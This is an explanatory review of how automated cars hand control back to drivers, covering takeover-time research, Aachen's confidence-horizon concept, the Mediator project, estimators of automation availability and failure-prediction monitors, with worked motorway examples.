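# Predicting When a Driver Can Safely Take Over from an Automated Vehicle: Confidence Horizons and Diagnostic Takeover Requests

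## What happens when an automated car asks its driver to take over?

Conditionally automated cars drive themselves on some roads and in some conditions, and a person drives the rest of the time. While the automation is on, the driver may read, watch a film or play a game. When the car meets a situation it cannot handle, it sends a takeover request, which signals that the driver must resume driving. Since about 2010, human factors researchers have studied what happens in the seconds after a request. More recently, some have tried to give cars a way to predict whether a handover will work.

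Suppose a car is driving itself at 130 km/h in the centre lane of a three-lane motorway while its driver plays a game on a tablet. A broken-down vehicle is blocking the lane ahead. Fast traffic fills the left lane, but the right lane is free. The car must either stop behind the obstacle, with traffic coming up from behind, or move right. *Confidence Horizon for a Dynamic Balance Between Drivers and Vehicle Automation* (Herzberger, Usai and Flemisch, 2022) works through a case much like this one. The legal maximum under UN Regulation 157, the international rule for automated lane keeping, is 130 km/h. *How should drivers' use of Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) be assessed?* (Bazilinskyy, Heikoop and colleagues) explains that the regulation permits this speed only for cars that can change lanes while bringing themselves to a stop. In this example, though, the car can only brake, and the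 driver must steer round the obstacle.

### Who has to watch the road

Whether the driver may play the game depends on the level of automation. The usual scale, from 0 to 5, comes from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). At level 2 the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road and step in at once when needed, without waiting for a signal. At level 3 the car does all the driving within set conditions, such as certain roads, speeds and weather. The driver may look away but must respond to a takeover request, which SAE calls a "request to intervene". At level 4 the car also does all the driving within set conditions, but it brings itself to a safe stop if nobody takes over, and the person in the driver's seat counts as a passenger.

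The driver may not play on the tablet at level 2 and can do so safely at level 4. At level 3 the driver may play on it but must take over when the car asks. SAE expects a level 3 car to keep driving for "at least several seconds" after the request but doesn't specify how many. Some level 3 cars can also stop themselves safely in some places, such as where there is a clear hard shoulder, but level 3 doesn't guarantee this everywhere.

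Drivers may watch the road more than the definition of level 3 automation requires. Bazilinskyy and colleagues put eight professional driving assessors in a car that seemed to drive itself through traffic jams while a hidden human drove it. The assessors knew they did not have to watch the road, but most of them did anyway. The rides were short and the assessors were unusually expert, so the study is weak evidence of how a commuter would behave after a few months of owning such a car. Few commuters own one yet, and some manufacturers have recently paused their level 3 systems, citing weak demand, costly hardware and the narrow conditions in which the systems work.

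### From the signal to a steady car

The driver first has to notice the request, and a driver who is looking at a game may miss a warning light alone. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) pooled 129 studies in a meta-analysis, *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, and found that drivers took over 1.41 seconds sooner after a sound or a vibration than after a purely visual signal, though each of those comparisons is based on five or fewer studies.

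The driver then looks up from the tablet to the road. Cao, Zhou and colleagues call this the orientation stage in *Towards standardized metrics for measuring takeover performance in conditionally automated driving*. At this stage, the driver acts largely on intuition and has not yet decided on a manoeuvre.

Understanding the scene takes longer. Researchers call this understanding situation awareness, meaning how well a driver perceives what is around the car, grasps what it means and foresees what will happen next. On the motorway, that means seeing a vehicle ahead, realising that it is stationary and in the car's own lane, and judging that the gap on the right will stay open. A glance at the side mirror is one of the few outward signs that a driver is building this awareness. Bazilinskyy and colleagues cite on-road work in which drivers needed at least 15 seconds before they watched the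 road ahead as they do in ordinary driving, which is much longer than most drivers take to act in an urgent takeover.

At the same time, the driver has to put down the tablet and move their hands and feet to the controls. Zhang and colleagues cite an experiment in which drivers took longer to move their arms from the task to the steering wheel than to perceive and process the request. However, hands on the wheel are poor evidence that a driver understands why the car issued the request. According to Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, the time drivers need to get physically ready changes little from one scenario to another, perhaps because the movement is mostly reflex.

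The driver then chooses between braking and changing lanes, and makes the first deliberate movement of the wheel or pedal. To finish the takeover, the driver still has to complete the manoeuvre and steady the car in its new lane, and control can be shaky for a while after the automation has switched off.

### The same events on a clock

Suppose the car sends its request seven seconds before it would hit the broken-down vehicle, a lead time often used in experiments with distracted drivers. At 130 km/h the car travels 36 metres a second, so the broken-down vehicle is 253 metres away when the driver gets the request.

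Those seven seconds are the time budget, which runs from the takeover request until the car reaches the hazard or, if there is no hazard, the limit of its automation, such as the point where the lane markings stop. The takeover time runs from the request until the driver starts to drive. If the driver first turns the wheel after three seconds, the takeover buffer is the four seconds left for getting into the right lane.

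If nobody takes over, the car performs a minimum risk manoeuvre, usually braking to a stop. At 5 m/s², which is firm braking but well below what tyres can achieve on a dry road, stopping from 130 km/h takes 130 metres. The car therefore has to start braking 3.4 seconds after the request, when half of the time budget remains.

| Seconds after the request | Distance to the obstacle | Event |
|---|---|---|
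| 0 | 253 m | Takeover request; the time budget starts |
| 3.0 | 144 m | The driver first turns the wheel; the takeover time ends and the takeover buffer starts |
| 3.4 | 130 m | Last moment to begin a stop at 5 m/s² if nobody has taken over |
| 7.0 | 0 m | The car would hit the obstacle; the time budget ends |

Researchers don't use these terms consistently. *When terminology hinders research* (Maggi, Romano and colleagues, 2022) traces part of the confusion to an influential 2013 paper by Gold and colleagues, which used "take-over time" to mean the time budget, or how far in advance the driver is warned. "Remaining action time" also has two meanings. Gold and colleagues used it for all the time left after the driver's first input, while the 2020 ISO standard also subtracts the time the driver needs for the manoeuvre.

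Researchers who agree that the takeover time ends when the driver starts to drive can still define starting differently, so two laboratories could report different times for the same takeover. Cao and colleagues reviewed 71 papers and listed ten end points. The most common was a steering angle of 2 degrees or a brake pedal pressed to 10 per cent of its travel, but the steering threshold alone ranged from 0.25 to 10 degrees. Thirty papers recorded when the driver switched the automation off.

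### How long drivers take

The 129 studies in the meta-analysis by Zhang and colleagues yielded 520 takeover times from 4,556 participants. Each time is the average for a group of people in one experimental condition, not a single takeover, although the 2026 review by Liang and colleagues calls them "takeover cases". The times range from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an average of 2.72 seconds. Individual drivers vary more than group averages do. In one experiment listed in the same review, with a time budget of ten seconds at 100 km/h, takeover times ranged from 1.4 to 6.7 seconds, with a median of 3.5 seconds.

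The extremes come from very different tasks. The slowest group had a 60-second countdown and took nearly 20 seconds. Near the other end, participants who had to brake for a conspicuous red stop sign needed 0.87 seconds. Drivers take longer when they have more time. In experiments that compared a long time budget with a short one, the long one added 1.35 seconds on average. Zhang and colleagues explain this with a distinction from research on ordinary braking, between how fast people can act and how fast they think they need to. When drivers have time, they check the mirrors and shift in the seat before they touch the controls. A long takeover time may therefore be a sign of care, which makes it hard to use as a measure of ability.

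Holding a device added 1.33 seconds to takeover time, while a visual task that left the hands free, such as watching a mounted screen, added 0.29 seconds. Age had no consistent effect. Drivers were one second faster in their second takeover of an experiment than in their first, and most of the studies tested each participant more than once. The published averages therefore probably underestimate how long a driver would take to respond to a first urgent request after months without one.

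Gold, Happee and Bengler (2018), in *Modeling take-over performance in level 3 conditionally automated vehicles*, found a similar ranking of factors in 753 simulator takeovers. Time budget, traffic density and repetition strongly influenced how drivers performed, while age and the non-driving task explained little. The result for the non-driving task is more consistent with Zhang and colleagues' analysis than it seems, because most of the delay they found came from holding a device.

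Zhang and colleagues' statistical model gives a rough estimate for the motorway scene. It predicts a mean takeover time of 2.15 seconds for an urgent request with a sound, when the driver is busy with a visual task but has nothing in their hands and no other traffic to consider. If the driver is holding the tablet and there is traffic in the next lane, the prediction rises to about 3.25 seconds. The car in the scene has to start braking at 3.4 seconds. An average driver would just make it, but many drivers are slower, some much slower, and the slowest takeovers are the ones that lead to collisions.

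The data have two flaws that bias the averages in opposite directions. People who never reacted have no takeover time, so leaving them out makes the averages too short. Nearly all the studies took place in simulators, where nobody can get hurt, so drivers may feel less need to hurry. Bazilinskyy and colleagues cite an on-road study in which drivers responded faster than in simulators. Liang and colleagues calculated a mean of only 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers that four manufacturers reported, although the means for individual manufacturers ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds. The size of each bias is unknown, so the 3.25 seconds is only a guide to the order of magnitude.

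### Why a fast takeover can be a bad one

In this scene, one driver might look up, see the obstacle and swerve left into the occupied lane after 1.5 seconds. Another might check the right-hand mirror and move over after three seconds. Judged by takeover time alone, the first driver did better, even though the second responded more safely.

Zhang and colleagues cite several experiments that show milder versions of this, in which drivers under high mental load or with little time to take over reacted quickly and then braked or steered dangerously hard. Short takeover times occur mostly in urgent situations, so a short time can be a sign of danger. Hard braking also shifts some of the risk to the driver behind.

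In *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving*, Liang, Kästle and colleagues (2025) separately examined what influences the speed and the quality of a takeover. In their simulator, 57 drivers each went through nine takeovers with a time budget of seven seconds, while doing a memory task of varying difficulty in light or heavy traffic. The researchers trained models on 466 usable takeovers to see which information about the driver improved the predictions. Drivers with better situation awareness responded faster, especially in their reflexive first movements. The quality of the driving depended more on spare capacity, meaning the driver's ability minus what the situation demands, so a driver can understand the scene immediately and still be unable to handle it well.

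Researchers judge takeover quality mostly from the car's movements. Cao and colleagues sorted the measures into five groups. The table lists the most common measure in each group and how many of the 71 papers used it. Time to collision is the number of seconds until two vehicles would collide if both kept their present speed.

| Aspect | Measure | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Safety margin | Shortest time to collision | 17 |
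| | Number of collisions | 7 |
| Speed | Average speed after the takeover | 11 |
| | Strongest acceleration or deceleration | 7 |
| Lane keeping | Variation of the car's position in its lane | 19 |
| Steering | Variation of the steering wheel angle | 11 |
| | Number or rate of steering reversals | 8 |
| Braking | Number or rate of brake inputs | 3 |

Questionnaires about workload, comfort and perceived risk supplement these measures. The measures can contradict each other. For example, a driver who brakes abruptly keeps a long time to collision and scores well on safety margin, but the stop is harsh. No accepted formula combines the measures, so almost every study defines a successful takeover slightly differently.

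### Choosing before the driver has acted

All these measures describe a takeover after it has happened, but the car has to judge beforehand whether the driver can take over. In the design that Herzberger and colleagues sketch, the automation detects the broken-down vehicle and, before sending any request, estimates whether enough time remains for a handover. It has to assume that a driver absorbed in something else has no situation awareness. If the time looks too short, the car immediately starts a minimum risk manoeuvre and tells the driver that it is blocking a takeover. If the time looks sufficient, the car sends the request, but it must still start the manoeuvre if the driver seems unlikely to understand the situation soon enough.

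If the car brakes for a driver who would have coped, it stops needlessly in the centre lane of a motorway, but if it waits for a driver who will not cope, it uses up the distance it needs to stop. Averages are not enough to decide between braking and waiting, and Zhang and colleagues say that their data cannot show what time budget would be safe. In the scene, if the driver has not touched the wheel three seconds after the request, the car has 0.4 seconds left to choose, or about 14 metres of road. From the wheel and pedals alone, it cannot distinguish a driver who is about to act from one who is not.

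## What is a confidence horizon?

A confidence horizon is a pair of forecasts that an automated car makes about the road ahead. One is how long the automation can keep driving safely, and the other is how soon the driver could safely take over. A handover can work if the driver will be ready before the automation reaches its limit. Otherwise the car has to stop by itself, and the forecasts should make this clear while the obstacle is still hundreds of metres away. In the motorway scene, the car would then have more than 14 metres of road in which to choose between braking and waiting.

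The idea comes from ergonomics researchers at RWTH Aachen University in Germany, including Frank Flemisch, Nicolas Herzberger and Marcel Usai. In a 2022 sketch, Herzberger and colleagues draw both forecasts as distances, marked by lines across the road in front of the car. One line is labelled "Human can take over from here" and the other "Up to here can the automation". If the driver's line is nearer, the stretch between the lines is a safety buffer, where either the driver or the automation could drive safely. If the automation's line is nearer, the stretch is a safety gap, where neither could. They call this gap a "control deficit".

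The car makes both forecasts, so "confidence" means the automation's confidence in its own ability and in the driver's. Neither forecast uses the driver's own judgment of readiness, and the driver may feel ready long before or long after the time the car estimates.

How far away the driver's line falls also depends on the task. In Herzberger and colleagues' example, the driver could safely move from highly automated to partially automated driving, in which the car still does some of the work, but could not go straight to manual driving. Moving to partial automation is little help with the broken-down vehicle, because someone has to steer into the right lane and the car cannot.

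### From a diagram to a road

The concept grew out of RWTH Aachen's research project *Systemergonomics for cooperative interacting vehicles*, which studied how people and automation should work together in normal driving, at the system's limits and when the system fails. A confidence horizon can help only with problems that the car detects early. A car can often detect a limit in advance, such as a blocked lane, but a sensor may fail without warning. In a sudden failure, the automation's line jumps back to the front bumper, and a driver who is playing a game is immediately in a safety gap.

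Flemisch, Schwalm and colleagues (2019), in *Human System Integration at System Limits and System Failure*, identified the driver's ability to take over as a crucial element of such a system and presented a model for determining it during the drive. They mentioned the confidence horizon only in the outlook, as a way to bridge the "dangerous valleys of automation", their term for the middle of the automation scale, where the car drives well enough for people to stop paying attention but still needs them.

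The idea started with a diagram that showed, for each level of automation, who has to control the car and who is able to. A white triangle between the driver's ability and the automation's ability marked the deficit. The 2022 sketch laid this diagram along a motorway, so the triangle's length represented a distance on the road.

*Human system patterns for interaction and cooperation of automated vehicles and humans* (Flemisch, Usai and colleagues, 2023) proposes a way to estimate the driver's half of the horizon. In a diagnostic takeover request, the car asks the driver to take over and analyses how the driver orients to the request. Flemisch and colleagues expect this to reveal unsafe takeovers early and lead to fewer minimum risk manoeuvres.

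To decide whether to send a takeover request, the car has to estimate how soon the driver can take over, but it can observe the driver's reaction only after sending the request. It can base its first estimate on how long distracted drivers usually take and what its cameras show, then correct that estimate using the driver's reaction.

The group has since tried the concept on 20 people in a driving simulator. Its more general work has moved to other ideas. In *Beyond Levels of Automation*, Flemisch, Herzberger and colleagues (2024) do not mention confidence horizons. They treat the minimum risk manoeuvre as a separate operating mode, meant to prevent the worst outcomes until a driver can recover.

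### How the car uses the two forecasts

In the motorway scene, if there is a safety gap, the car starts the minimum risk manoeuvre at once, without a request. If there is a safety buffer, it sends the request in two stages, an approach that Herzberger and colleagues take from earlier work on staged warnings. The first stage should make the driver look up and start to understand the scene. If the car predicts that this won't be enough, it adds a more urgent warning.

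Throughout this time, the automation keeps driving, and it gives up control only once the driver has successfully taken over. A simple system, by contrast, switches itself off as it sounds the alarm. If the driver cannot or will not take over, the car performs the minimum risk manoeuvre.

The car should not abandon the handover too readily, because a successful takeover might well be safer than the minimum risk manoeuvre, which Herzberger and colleagues call "possibly still risky". The decision therefore depends on both how likely the takeover is to succeed and whether the car can still stop.

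### The size of the buffer

Herzberger and colleagues draw the comparison and give no formula for it, but it amounts to a subtraction. The symbols that follow are not theirs. Let tA be the last moment at which the automation can drive and tH the first moment at which the driver can, both in seconds from now. The buffer is then

B = tA − tH

A positive B is a safety buffer and a negative B is a safety gap.

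Suppose the car detects the broken-down vehicle eight seconds ahead and forecasts that the driver will be able to drive in six. Then tA = 8, tH = 6 and B = 2 seconds. At 130 km/h, the car travels 72 metres in two seconds. If the driver were asleep and needed ten seconds, B would be −2, and neither the automation nor the driver could drive the car safely for two seconds.

Six seconds is longer than the takeover times of two to three seconds in most experiments, but those times end when the driver starts to drive. tH is the moment from which the driver can drive safely, so using an average takeover time in its place would overstate the buffer.

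The automation's deadline is similarly easy to misjudge. Herzberger and colleagues point out that if the driver does not take over, the automation has to use up its time reserve for the minimum risk manoeuvre. The car would hit the obstacle at eight seconds, but it needs 130 metres to stop, so it has to start braking 3.6 seconds before then.

| Seconds from now | Distance to the obstacle | Event |
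|---|---|---|
| 0 | 289 m | The car detects the obstacle and makes both forecasts |
| 4.4 | 130 m | Last moment to begin a stop at 5 m/s² |
| 6.0 | 72 m | The driver can drive safely (tH) |
| 8.0 | 0 m | The car would hit the obstacle (tA) |

The car has to start braking 1.6 seconds before the driver is ready. So although B is positive, the car cannot wait for this driver and still have room to stop if the driver doesn't take over. To do both, it would have to detect the obstacle at least 9.6 seconds ahead, or 347 metres away.

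The reserve also varies. *Forecast Horizon for Automated Safety Actions in Automated Driving Systems* (Mehmed, Antlanger and colleagues, 2019) gives equations for how far ahead a car must forecast for its safety actions, and applies them to two driving scenarios under different road conditions and speed limits. In the motorway scene, a slippery road that limited braking to 3 m/s² would increase the braking distance to 217 metres. The car would then have to start braking two seconds after it detected the obstacle, leaving hardly any time for a takeover request.

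Braking early can also help the driver. If the car starts to brake at 4.4 seconds and the driver is ready at six seconds, the car has slowed to 101 km/h and is 79 metres from the obstacle. The driver then has 2.8 seconds to steer round it, instead of two seconds at 130 km/h. This works only if the driver may take over while the car is braking. In the 2022 sketch, the driver may not do this, but in the version used in the later simulator test, drivers could override the braking. The restriction protects against a panicked swerve into the left lane, but it also stops a driver who becomes ready a second late from taking over.

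The driver also needs time for the manoeuvre. *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) calculates the time budget as a predicted takeover time plus the takeover buffer that drivers prefer. By that logic, a driver who is ready with two seconds left has regained control but has not yet avoided the obstacle. Comparing tA and tH can account for the manoeuvre, for instance if tA is defined as the last moment at which starting a lane change would still work. The car's designers would have to specify that tA includes the manoeuvre, because otherwise the same B could describe either a comfortable handover or a near miss.

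### Adding uncertainty

So far both forecasts have been exact, which no forecast is. Suppose the error in tA has a standard deviation of 1 second and the error in tH one of 1.5 seconds, and that the errors are independent and follow a normal distribution. These figures are only for illustration. The standard deviation of B is then

√(1² + 1.5²) = 1.8 seconds

The forecast buffer of two seconds is only 1.1 standard deviations above zero, so the chance of an actual gap is about 13 per cent, or roughly one handover in eight. To reduce that chance to 1 per cent, the car would need a forecast buffer of 4.2 seconds, or 151 metres.

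Better forecasts would also lower the chance of a gap, and in this example improving the driver forecast helps more. Halving the error in tH lowers the chance from 13 to about 5 per cent, while halving the error in tA lowers it only to 10.

The reserve for braking changes the result much more. If the car has to begin its stop at 4.4 seconds on average, the chance that the driver is ready by then is only about 19 per cent. A car that always kept its full reserve would stop about four times out of five, even though the forecast showed a buffer.

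These figures rest on optimistic assumptions. The two errors may be correlated, because a confusing scene can make the automation fail earlier than forecast and also slow the driver down. With a correlation of −0.5, the chance of a gap rises from 13 to 18 per cent. Drivers' times also probably do not follow a normal distribution, since a few people take far longer than the rest, and some never respond and so have no tH.

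Herzberger and colleagues do not define confidence as a probability. They describe the system's confidence in its own ability and in the driver's, but give no scale or threshold. A line labelled "Human can take over from here" could therefore mean that half of drivers would be ready at that point, or that nearly all would.

The choice of threshold can reverse the result. With the errors above, the driver has an even chance of being ready at six seconds, but a 99 per cent chance only at 9.5. The automation has an even chance of still being able to drive at eight seconds, and a 99 per cent chance at 5.7. The same forecasts therefore show a two-second buffer at even odds and a 3.8-second gap at 99 per cent. Requiring 99 per cent from each forecast separately is stricter than requiring a 99 per cent chance of an overlap, but the two-second buffer fails that test too. Until somebody sets a threshold,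 a confidence horizon is a good way to think about a handover, but engineers can't yet program it as a rule.

### Who decides who drives

In the Aachen design, software between the driver and the automation, called a mediator, uses the forecasts to decide whether to start, block or cancel a handover. *Mediating the Interaction between Human and Automation during the Arbitration Processes*, an earlier paper by Baltzer, Altendorf and colleagues in the same group, set out a basic concept and a first study of how such software could settle conflicts over control.

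The mediator in the 2022 sketch can divide control at several levels, from choosing the route and the manoeuvre down to keeping the car steady in its lane. It also monitors the driver to predict their intentions and involvement. In the group's later work, the software estimates four things for both the driver and the automation: how useful it would be for each to drive, and whether each is able to drive, intends to, and is already doing so. The confidence horizon covers only ability, so it doesn't account for a driver who has looked up, understood the scene and could take over, but won't because they assume the car will cope.

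*Beyond Levels of Automation* adds that capability, authority, control and responsibility have to be consistent with one another. They cannot be consistent in a safety gap, because a level 3 car relies on its driver to respond to the takeover request when the car's own forecast is that the driver will be unable to.

The European project Mediator developed a similar system independently of the Aachen sketch. According to the project's final report in the European Commission's CORDIS database, *MEdiating between Driver and Intelligent Automated Transport systems on Our Roads*, the system monitors the driver and the automation and establishes which is "fittest to drive". Its decision software recommends switches between levels of automation, triggers corrective actions, enforces emergency actions and supplies information for the driver's display.

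Mediator's forecasts are more clearly defined than the Aachen lines. Two Connected Automated Driving articles describe four of these forecasts: *MEDIATOR behind the scenes*, on monitoring the automation, and its companion piece, on monitoring the driver.

| Mediator's forecast | What it estimates | Counterpart in B |
|---|---|---|
| Time to automation unfitness | When the automation will no longer be fit to drive | tA |
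| Time to driver fitness | When the driver will be able to drive safely | tH |
| Time to automation fitness | When the automation will be fit to drive again | None |
| Time to driver unfitness | When the driver will no longer be able to drive safely | None |

The forecasts without a counterpart apply to handovers in the opposite direction, such as from a tired driver to the automation. Herzberger and colleagues allow for these handovers too, though their example doesn't require them.

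Making such a forecast is harder than defining it. SWOV, the Dutch institute for road safety research, noted during the project that fatigue and distraction are known signs of an unfit driver and can be measured, but that there were no established methods for assessing the fitness of automation.

*A Markov Decision Process approach to human-autonomous driving control logic* (Vermunt, 2020), a master's thesis written for the project, shows how the decision could take uncertainty into account. A Markov decision process is a mathematical model for choosing actions step by step when their results are partly random. In Vermunt's version, each factor that affects the driver or the automation has a current value, an uncertainty and a prediction. The software can change the level of automation or act on the driver, such as with an alarm that raises attention. It looks for the plan that gives the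 most comfort without breaking a safety limit. For example, if mist is about to hide the lane markings, it should return control to the driver beforehand.

Vermunt compared the model with a simpler set of rules in a purpose-built computer simulation and found the model "very promising". The inputs were simulated because the rest of the system was still under development. The model works in steps of roughly a couple of seconds, which suits mist. In the motorway scene, however, only 4.4 seconds pass between detecting the obstacle and having to brake, so the software could make a decision only two or three times.

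The full project tested six prototypes, including two vehicles and two driving simulators, with more than 200 participants. CORDIS lists less distracted driving and greater use of the automation among the benefits. It also estimates that the system could have prevented 17,738 rear-end collisions in Germany in 2019, but this assumes the system is 50 per cent effective. None of these results measures how often the forecasts were right.

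### Whether to show the horizon to the driver

Herzberger and colleagues planned to project both lines onto the road through a head-up display, which shows information on the windscreen, to help the driver grasp the situation quickly. The Aachen group had already presented this idea to 12 people in 2020, five on site and seven online because of the pandemic. The participants saw pictures of the broken-down vehicle with the lines visible. The four versions had either a safety buffer or a safety gap, and either ten or three seconds to a collision. The researchers then asked them to sketch what the car should show its driver.

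Six of the 12 participants would never show the horizon to the driver. Five would show only the automation's half, and only under certain conditions. One would display the horizon directly. Participants objected most to the forecast of the driver's own ability, which they found confusing or uncanny.

Most of them also did not fully understand the pictures with a safety gap. They couldn't see why a car that was failing at that moment would still provide information. A car can detect an obstacle that it cannot steer around, but they did not distinguish the car's ability to detect an obstacle from its ability to avoid it. They did want the car to tell them when it was carrying out a minimum risk manoeuvre and that they could take over only after it had finished.

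The twelve participants only looked at still pictures and never had to take over a car, so their answers cannot settle how a display should work. The answers are better evidence of what people find strange than of what would help in an emergency. The group concluded that the horizon is useful for designing handovers and starting them in time, but that designers should be careful about displaying it.

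Mediator's designers wanted to show drivers more of the horizon than the participants did. SWOV states in the project's requirements that drivers must know "clearly and at all times" how long the current level of automation will last. This requirement concerns only the automation's half of the horizon, which five of the 12 participants would also have shown to drivers in some conditions, so the two positions conflict less than they seem to.

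The participants' own sketches were more practical. Participants preferred not to read text in a critical situation. Five liked the idea of showing the path for a lane change, and four wanted a general warning in the corners of the view. In the simulator test that followed, the display covered the occupied left lane with a translucent red wall and showed a green arrow pointing right.

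## How can the automation tell how long it can keep driving safely?

The automation's deadline was given in the motorway scene, where the car detected the broken-down vehicle eight seconds before it would hit it. A real car has to estimate its deadline, and how well it can do so depends on what will end the automated drive. The map shows where a motorway ends. It doesn't show a broken-down vehicle, but the sensors can detect one as the car approaches. If low sun blinds the camera and the software treats the road as clear, the car can't estimate a deadline because it hasn't detected a problem.

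### What ends an automated drive

An automated system's operational design domain is the set of conditions it was designed for. A detailed map can show in advance where a route leaves this domain, and the NDS Association's *NDS.Live Specification* (2026), a standard for map data in cars, is partly meant for this purpose. The automation can then estimate how much time it has left from the distance and the car's speed. If the motorway ends in two kilometres and the car is travelling at 130 km/h, the automation has about 55 seconds left, or longer if traffic slows the car.

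Other limits move or appear without notice. CEDR, an organisation of European road directors, distinguishes planned from unplanned departures from the domain, and fixed from variable locations. Roadworks, for example, can move from one week to the next. *Operational Design Domain Exit Detection and Risk Assessment for Roadworks Scenarios* (Subramanian, Sajikumar and Büker, 2026) proposes using a camera to detect roadworks that take the car out of its domain, then assessing the risk to help select a minimum risk manoeuvre. The car can't warn the driver about such roadworks until they come into view.

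Some failures never show up in the car's own data. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) describes two ways a test drive can return to manual control. In a "passive disengagement", the car detects a fault or a dangerous situation and ends the automated drive itself. In an "active disengagement", the car detects no problem, but the human supervisor sees one and steps in. A level 3 driver who is playing a game is not supervising, so nobody can make the active disengagement.

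### Mediator's two times

Two of the Mediator project's four forecasts concern the automation: its time to unfitness when it is driving and its time to fitness when the human is driving. Both require a measure of fitness that the car can forecast along the route. The project's early method, as summarised by SWOV, scored fitness by how often the automation switches itself off or the driver overrides it in given conditions, with fewer interruptions meaning higher fitness. The time to unfitness is the time until the forecast score first drops below a threshold. Because the result is an estimate, Connected Automated Driving describes it as having a most likely value, a worst case and a best case.

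*Towards self-aware vehicle automation for improved usability and safer automation mediation* (De Campos, Knauss and colleagues, 2024) describes a working version built in a research car based on a Volvo XC90. The car had a level 2 system called Pilot Assist. Without using any knowledge of the system's design, the researchers recorded when it was available and looked for road conditions that correlated with its availability.

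They collected 20 hours of data on a Swedish route of about 60 km, with city streets, rural roads, a divided highway, roundabouts, roadworks and stretches with worn or missing lane markings. Most of the driving was in dry weather and light traffic. From these data they derived four baseline rules. Automation could be available only if:

- the road was a highway or a rural road
- the centre lane marking was visible
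- the road was straight or gently curved
- the planned route did not turn onto another road or pass through a roundabout

The ban on city streets was the researchers' own decision. Pilot Assist can sometimes be switched on in a city, but they considered cities too complex for it to drive in safely.

The estimator divides the route into ten-metre segments and gives each condition a coefficient between 0 and 1, such as 0.83 for light rain and 0.75 for roadworks. The researchers set the coefficients using engineering judgment and data from the first route. The fitness score is five times the product of all the coefficients, so a single zero rules out automation.

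The automation counts as available if its score reaches a chosen threshold, of which there are three. The pragmatic threshold, 3.76, is based on what the car reported. The conservative one assumes that the automation will do worse than usual, and the optimistic one assumes that it will do better. The table applies the published coefficients to a highway where all other conditions are ideal.

| Condition | Score | Conservative (4.95) | Pragmatic (3.76) | Optimistic (1.99) |
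|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing unusual | 5.00 | Available | Available | Available |
| Right lane marking missing | 4.90 | No | Available | Available |
| Light rain | 4.15 | No | Available | Available |
| Roadworks | 3.75 | No | No | Available |
| Light rain and congestion | 3.44 | No | No | Available |
| Sharp bend | 2.50 | No | No | Available |
| Centre lane marking missing | 0 | No | No | No |

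The car then finds the next segment where the automation's fitness to drive changes and divides the distance to it by the expected speed. The result is the time to unfitness if automation is on, or the time to fitness if it is off.

Multiplying the coefficients assumes that each condition has the same proportional effect regardless of the others. This assumption is convenient but doubtful, since rain probably matters more where the lane markings are already worn.

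### How accurate the forecasts were

De Campos and colleagues validated the estimator on a different route, first with 16 hours of recorded driving and then with 70 hours on public roads. Seven test drivers drove the route in one-hour laps. All of them worked for the companies involved and were familiar with prototype cars.

The estimator was nearly always right about whether Pilot Assist would be available. Its "available" forecasts were correct 99.2 per cent of the time, and it identified 99.6 per cent of the driving in which Pilot Assist was available. For "unavailable", the figures were 98.8 and 97.5 per cent. The last figure matters most for safety, because it means the estimator forecast "available" for 2.5 per cent of the driving in which Pilot Assist was unavailable.

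These results are less independent than they appear, because the researchers kept correcting the data for the second route to fix errors in locating the car on the map and in labelling the road. They warn that these corrections may explain the high accuracy. The car also had no live weather or traffic data, so they could study those inputs only in simulation. The work shows that the estimator can learn a route well once someone has carefully described it.

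De Campos and colleagues also compared the first forecast for each stretch of road with the time the car took to reach the change. The errors stayed within about 60 seconds, and most were within 20 seconds. Stretches lasted from a few seconds to ten minutes, and the longer ones were harder to forecast. The estimate improved as the car got closer, and the drivers perceived it as very accurate.

A 20-second error in the prediction is tolerable when the limit is minutes away. Mediator gave drivers their first warning to prepare 30 seconds before the predicted end of automation, so the error had to be much smaller by then. In the motorway scene, a 20-second error would be more than twice the time available.

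### Available does not mean safe

Pilot Assist's availability is useful to predict but a poor substitute for tA, the last moment at which the automation can drive safely. A level 2 system can be available while making a mistake, because it relies on the driver to notice and correct such mistakes.

In the motorway scene, the road is a straight highway with clear markings, so it scores 5.00 and passes even the conservative threshold. None of the coefficients represents a stationary vehicle in the lane. If a traffic service reported the incident, the coefficient for slow traffic would reduce the score to 4.15, which still counts as available under the pragmatic threshold. The estimator would therefore forecast that the automation could keep driving, even though a broken-down vehicle is stopped in its lane.

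Mediator's original definition of poor performance came closer to measuring safety because it included crashes and drivers' overrides as well as the system switching itself off. But overrides and crashes are much rarer than changes in availability, so estimating their rate for every combination of road, weather and traffic would take far more than 20 hours of driving.

### Learning to recognise a coming failure

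Researchers can train a second program, called a monitor, instead of writing rules about roads. The monitor learns to recognise when the driving software is about to fail. *Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving* (2018) presented an early version, which learned to alert the driver if the software's choice of speed or steering angle was likely to be wrong at any point in the next two seconds.

Liang, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Representation Probing for Risk Anticipation in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, still use a two-second window, but their monitor reads the driving software's internal signals. They tested it on three end-to-end driving models, which are neural networks that turn sensor data directly into a planned path. These models represent other road users, the car's own motion and the map separately. The monitor scores the risk of each element in these representations,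 then combines the scores so that one high score, such as for a crossing pedestrian, isn't lost in an average with dozens of low ones.

The researchers ran the driving models through 220 simulated routes and recorded collisions, ignored red lights and stop signs, and departures from the route. They trained the monitor on 132 routes, tuned it on 44 and tested it on the other 44. The threshold allowed false alarms in up to 5 per cent of the moments when no failure was near, or up to three minutes in an hour of uneventful driving.

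| Driving model | Failures with a warning | Average warning time, counting misses as zero | Average warning time when there was a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| DriveTransformer | 50% | 0.70 s | 1.4 s |
| UniAD | 73% | 1.12 s | 1.6 s |
| VAD | 71% | 1.23 s | 1.7 s |

The last column is the warning time divided by the share of failures with a warning. The results somewhat overstate how well the monitor works, because one alarm at any point in the two seconds before a failure counts as a warning. On UniAD, an older method in the same comparison was hardly better than chance at telling dangerous moments from safe ones, yet it warned of 49 per cent of failures by this measure. Some of the new monitor's successes are probably luck too, although it told dangerous moments from safe ones much better than the older methods did.

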